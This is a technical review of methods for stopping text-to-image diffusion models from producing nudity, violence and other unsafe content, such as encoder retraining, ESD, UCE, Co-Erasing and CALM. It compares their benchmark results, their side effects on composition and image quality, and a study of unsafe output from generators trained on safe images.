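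The method reduced the share of inappropriate images from 40% to 12% on I2P, the prompt collection from the Safe Latent Diffusion study, when it targeted that study's list of unsafe terms. A negative prompt with the same terms reduced the share to 19%. With the method, FID rose only from 14.30 to 15.13.

### Retraining the text encoder

In 2025, Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, changed the encoder itself, so that unsafe prompts get different embeddings from the start:

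1. Encode 6,911 pairs of unsafe and safe prompts with the original encoder.
2. For each unsafe prompt, find the safe prompt with the least similar embedding, $s^*$. Subtract a multiple of the vector $n$ for "nudity" to get a target, $t=s^*-\lambda n/\lVert n\rVert$.
3. Train a copy of the encoder to move unsafe prompts to their targets while leaving safe prompts where they were. Also train it to give "nudity" the same embedding as an empty prompt.

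In images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from I2P prompts, a nudity detector found 851 exposed body parts before retraining and 16 afterwards. With SAFREE instead of retraining, it found 263. The retraining took about 90 seconds and did not slow image generation.

Because the method picks the least similar safe prompt, it can discard the rest of a request along with the nudity. In one of the paper's examples, an unsafe prompt produces a painting of a fox. In another, though, the picture still shows the actor named in the prompt.

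To cover violence, hate and other harms, Ahn and Jung added training prompts and neutralised the single text "nudity, blood, politics" instead of "nudity". The share of flagged images, averaged over six categories, fell from 30.1% to 1.9%, but FID rose from 16.57 to 19.10.

### Editing the generator's weights

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) trains a copy of the generator to do by itself what a negative prompt does from outside. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, write its objective as

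$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\propto\frac{P(x)}{P(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The more clearly an image $x$ shows the concept $c$, the less probable it becomes. For noise predictions, this means training the new model to satisfy

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z,c)=\epsilon(z,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon(z,c)-\epsilon(z,\varnothing)\big]$$

where the original model supplies everything on the right. In the earlier example, the weapons value was 0.1 for the empty prompt and 1.0 for "weapons". With $\eta=1$, the new model learns to respond to "weapons" with −0.8. The concept enters the calculation only as the embedding of a word, so ESD learns from the original generator's response to that one embedding.

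UCE (Unified Concept Editing) calculates new weights directly. It replaces the generator's cross-attention matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$. For each matrix, it minimises

$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

Here $E$ is the set of concepts to erase, $c_i^*$ is the embedding of a replacement for concept $i$, and $P$ is the set of concepts to preserve. The first sum makes the generator respond to an erased concept as it did to the replacement, and the second keeps its other responses unchanged. When the inverse exists, the solution is

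$$W=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}W_{\text{old}}c_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P}W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the old matrix leaves them unchanged. A developer maps "knife" (1, 0) to (0, 0) and preserves "spoon" (0.6, 0.8). Only one matrix does both, and it sends "fork" (0.8, 0.6) to (0.45, 0.6), which points in the same direction as "spoon". The generator would therefore treat "fork" as a weaker "spoon". Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, which leaves more room to preserve other concepts, but a concept the developer forgot to preserve can still shift if its embedding overlaps with an erased one.

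### Erasing a combination while keeping its parts

An operator may want a generator that can draw children and knives but not a child holding a knife. UCE can't do this if the embedding of the combination is just the sum of its parts, because

$$W(c_{\text{child}}+c_{\text{knife}})=Wc_{\text{child}}+Wc_{\text{knife}}$$

A matrix that preserves the response to each part must then preserve the response to the combination. If "child" is (1, 0), "knife" is (0, 1) and the developer tries to map their sum to zero, the best compromise between removing the combination and preserving the parts leaves the combination at a third of its strength. It also changes "child" to (0.67, −0.33), so the word partly suppresses knives.

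Adding a coordinate for holding makes an exact solution possible, but a poor one. If "a child holding a knife" is (1, 1, 0.2), as in the earlier example of a negative prompt, one matrix leaves "child" and "knife" unchanged and sends the combination to zero. The same matrix sends "a cook holding a knife" (0, 1, 0.2) to (−1, 0, 0), which removes the cook's knife. To keep that knife, the embedding would have to record who is holding it, which is a binding problem.

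These examples treat a whole phrase as one vector, whereas real generators receive a vector for each token, and UCE transforms each one separately. Methods that train more of the network aren't limited to linear maps, so they could learn to erase a combination from examples of it while preserving its parts and harmless combinations, using pictures of those. ESD's objective has no term for preserving such examples. A test would have to check that the parts survive, since the negative prompts that Zhang and colleagues tried on harmful pairs often worked by dropping one of the two concepts.

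### The cost to binding, spatial relations and counting

Erasing a concept can damage pictures unrelated to it. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) compared 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with a different method or setting for removing nudity. They measured removal on 200 nudity-related prompts from I2P, then gave the models harmless prompts, such as "a green banana and a brown dog", from the benchmarks T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval.

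The table shows how scores changed relative to the original model. All columns except the first and last come from T2I-CompBench++, which has eight categories.

| Method | Nudity removed | Colour | Spatial relations (2D) | Counting | Average of eight | GenEval average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 93.5% | −1.6% | −21.6% | −4.1% | +1.2% | −4.1% |
| SPM | 59.0% | −3.2% | +7.2% | −0.2% | +0.4% | +0.9% |
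| ACE | 99.5% | −1.7% | −31.2% | +1.4% | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −8.7% | −11.4% | −2.8% | −2.8% | – |
| FMN | 32.0% | −15.2% | −3.1% | −1.7% | −3.5% | −5.4% |
| SAFREE | 93.0% | −9.1% | −31.3% | −2.3% | −7.8% | – |
| ESD | 93.0% | −27.2% | −26.3% | −9.7% | −10.5% | −11.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −52.0% | −55.5% | −49.8% | −36.6% | −10.2% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −97.1% | −100% | −90.4% | −83.7% | −96.5% |

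The averages don't support the "consistent trade-off" between removing nudity and preserving composition that the abstract reports. ACE removed almost all nudity with no average loss, while FMN removed less than a third and lost 3.5%. Across all 17 versions, the rank correlation between the share of nudity removed and the average loss is about 0.33. Without the four most damaging methods, it is about −0.27, so the remaining methods that removed more nudity tended to lose slightly less. The paper's discussion is more qualified than its abstract and describes the damage as "neither uniform nor inevitable".

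The averages hide losses in spatial relations. Every method that removed more than 80% of the nudity lost at least 11% in that category. ACE's spatial score fell by 31.2%, but its average doesn't show this because its texture score rose by 9.1% and its shape score by 5.8%. However, the spatial losses are relative to a poor starting score of 0.117 out of 1, and the tables give no error margins. UCE's average rose slightly, but its GenEval score fell by 4.1%.

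ACE also did some damage to harmless prompts related to the erased concept. When the team made the nudity prompts harmless, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man", ACE's score for matching the prompt fell by 14.7%, compared with 1.8% for UCE.

Nearly all these methods start from the same CLIP text encoder, so the large differences between them come mainly from how they use its embeddings. AdvUnlearn is an exception because it retrains the encoder. Its colour score fell by about half, but its FID barely changed, from 17.87 to 18.48. FID can therefore miss severe damage to binding, so the good FID of Ahn and Jung's retrained encoder is weak evidence that it preserved binding.

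### Adding images to the description

Since one word can be too narrow a description of a concept, Li and colleagues tried using more words to describe nudity when removing it with ESD. The benefit soon levelled off while FID got worse. They also found that seemingly unrelated words, such as "birth", could still lead to nudity.

Their method, Co-Erasing, adds images to ESD's description of the concept:

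1. The original generator makes pictures from a prompt such as "a photo of nudity".
2. An image encoder turns them into embeddings. An attention step uses the concept's name to pick out the relevant features, so that erasing "church" doesn't also erase the trees around it.
3. Training uses ESD's formula with both the word and the image features as the concept. The finished generator doesn't need the images.

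| Description of nudity | Prompts that still produced nudity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 20.4% | 17.29 |
| Text and images | 4.3% | 22.98 |
| Text and images, relevant features only | 0.85% | 18.77 |

Li and colleagues attribute the limits of text to a gap between text and images, but the generator made the pictures in this experiment from a text prompt, so the word's embedding was enough to produce the concept. The pictures may help mainly because they show many forms of nudity that other prompts could also produce. Real photographs worked less well than generated ones, and 14.4% of prompts still produced nudity when they were used.

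### Whether "unsafe" is one concept

Words such as "violence" and "hate" cover many different scenes. To test whether one subspace can represent them all, Park and colleagues encoded 30 unsafe phrases in each of seven categories. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the vectors are spread. It was about 22 for a single category and 187 for all 210 phrases, so almost every phrase added a new direction. Subspaces fitted to six categories also covered the seventh much less well than they covered those six.

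A larger subspace covers more unsafe content but also removes more harmless content. A linear classifier trained to separate unsafe phrases from ordinary ones detected 94.5% of new unsafe phrases. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary phrases but 27.0% of harmless phrases on nearby subjects, such as combat sports and medical emergencies. Projecting away the unsafe subspace also distorted these nearby phrases more than ordinary ones, and the distortion grew with the size of the subspace.

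Park and colleagues conclude that no fixed target can both cover unsafe content and spare harmless content. This conclusion is convincing for methods that remove a subspace, although they measured pooled embeddings and SAFREE edits token embeddings. It is less convincing for other fixed rules, because their classifier was never trained on the nearby harmless phrases and might flag fewer of them if it were.

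Their own method, CALM, uses matched pairs of unsafe and harmless phrases:

1. Compare the prompt's embedding with both phrases in each pair. If it is closer to the harmless phrases in every category, leave it alone.
2. Otherwise, choose up to three categories. For each one, average the differences between the unsafe and harmless phrases to get a direction.
3. Move only the tokens that lie on the unsafe side, and only as far as needed to bring them to the harmless side.
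4. Apply a similar correction to the noise predictions during the first 30% of denoising.

Taking the difference between the two phrases in a pair cancels much of what they share, so contrasting a stabbing with surgery should leave the concept of wounds mostly intact. On 379 I2P prompts, CALM lowered the average unsafe rate over seven categories from 37.8% to 15.9%. FID on ordinary captions rose only slightly, from 24.53 to 24.68.

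An embedding edit that works with one generator may not work with another. On prompts designed to produce nudity despite safeguards, SAFREE reduced the success rate from 69.6% to 30.4% with SDXL, but only from 73.4% to 72.2% with FLUX.1. CALM reduced it to 24.1% with SDXL and 43.0% with FLUX.1.

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* divides each unsafe concept into families, such as blood, weapons and brutal acts within violence. Each family has its own unsafe terms, safe alternatives and optional example images. The method leaves the weights unchanged and makes three decisions during generation:

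- **When to act.** It compares the direction in which the prompt is steering the image with the direction for the broad concept. Once their cosine passes a threshold, the correction stays on.
- **Where to act.** Attention maps show which parts of the picture match each family, and each part goes to the family that matches it best.
- **How to act.** In each part, it steers away from that family's unsafe terms and towards its safe alternatives.

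The team tested the method on 60 prompts from each of seven I2P categories. A vision-language model judged whether each picture was safe and still relevant to the prompt. The success rate was 35.0% without protection, 54.5% with SAFREE and 73.6% with the new method. It fell to 67.6% when the team averaged all the families into one description per concept. Finer descriptions therefore account for 6 points of the 19-point lead over SAFREE, and other parts of the method account for most of the rest.

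The judge's relevance check makes a large difference. RECE, like UCE, calculates new weights directly. In one nudity test of RECE, none of the 79 pictures showed full nudity, but 45.6% no longer showed anything relevant, such as a recognisable person. A simple nudity detector could have counted all of those irrelevant pictures as successes.

### Unsafe output after training on safe images

Erasure methods start from a generator that has already learned the unwanted content. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if the training images don't contain it. They trained generators from scratch on about 8 million images each, varying only the share that a safety classifier had flagged. They then generated 10,000 images with each model, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to produce unsafe content.

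With no flagged images in training, 16.6% of the generated pictures were still unsafe. The rate rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were flagged, 25.5% at 5%, and 26.4% at 9.6%. For the 1,000 harmless prompts, the rate stayed around 1%. The 16.6% figure depends on the classifier, since three other classifiers gave between 9.2% and 19.3% for the same pictures.

The team retrained the generator with two other text encoders to measure the encoder's effect. One of them, SafeCLIP, is a version of CLIP trained to lose unsafe meanings.

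| Text encoder | Unsafe output, no flagged training images | Unsafe output, 1.2% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The drop from 16.6% with T5-Gemma to 9.6% with SafeCLIP overstates the effect of making an encoder safer, because the two encoders also differ in design and size. CLIP and SafeCLIP have the same design, and they differ by 5.1 points.

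Even that gap could partly be due to chance. When the team repeated the T5-Gemma training without flagged images, using five random seeds, the averages ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. The table of these runs may contain an error, because its first row and first column have the same numbers. With 1.2% flagged images, the averages varied by less than half a point, so the 5.5-point gap between CLIP and SafeCLIP probably reflects a real effect of the encoder.

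The first version of the paper attributed the remaining unsafe output to the encoder's own training. The comparison doesn't show this, because the test prompts are requests for unsafe content and reach the generator through the encoder. An encoder that gave every prompt the same vector would probably also lead to very little unsafe output, but it would make the generator useless. SafeCLIP's image quality scores are close to CLIP's, so it is far from that extreme, but it may still reduce unsafe output by weakening the request.

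In a later version of their paper, Friedrich and colleagues removed the encoder's unsafe direction from the embeddings. The unsafe rate didn't fall (15.6% before and 16.8% after), and they now attribute the remaining unsafe outputs to the generator. But the test doesn't rule out the encoder as a cause, because CALM's analysis suggests that one direction covers only a small part of unsafe content.

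Changes to the generator's training are better evidence that the generator contributes. With the same encoder, removing every training image that any of four classifiers flagged lowered the rate to 13.6%, while training on real photographs instead of synthetic images raised it to 23.1%. Fine-tuning the original model on about 3,100 attractive and entirely safe images raised its rate from 16.6% to 25.3%, a larger change than replacing CLIP with SafeCLIP produced.
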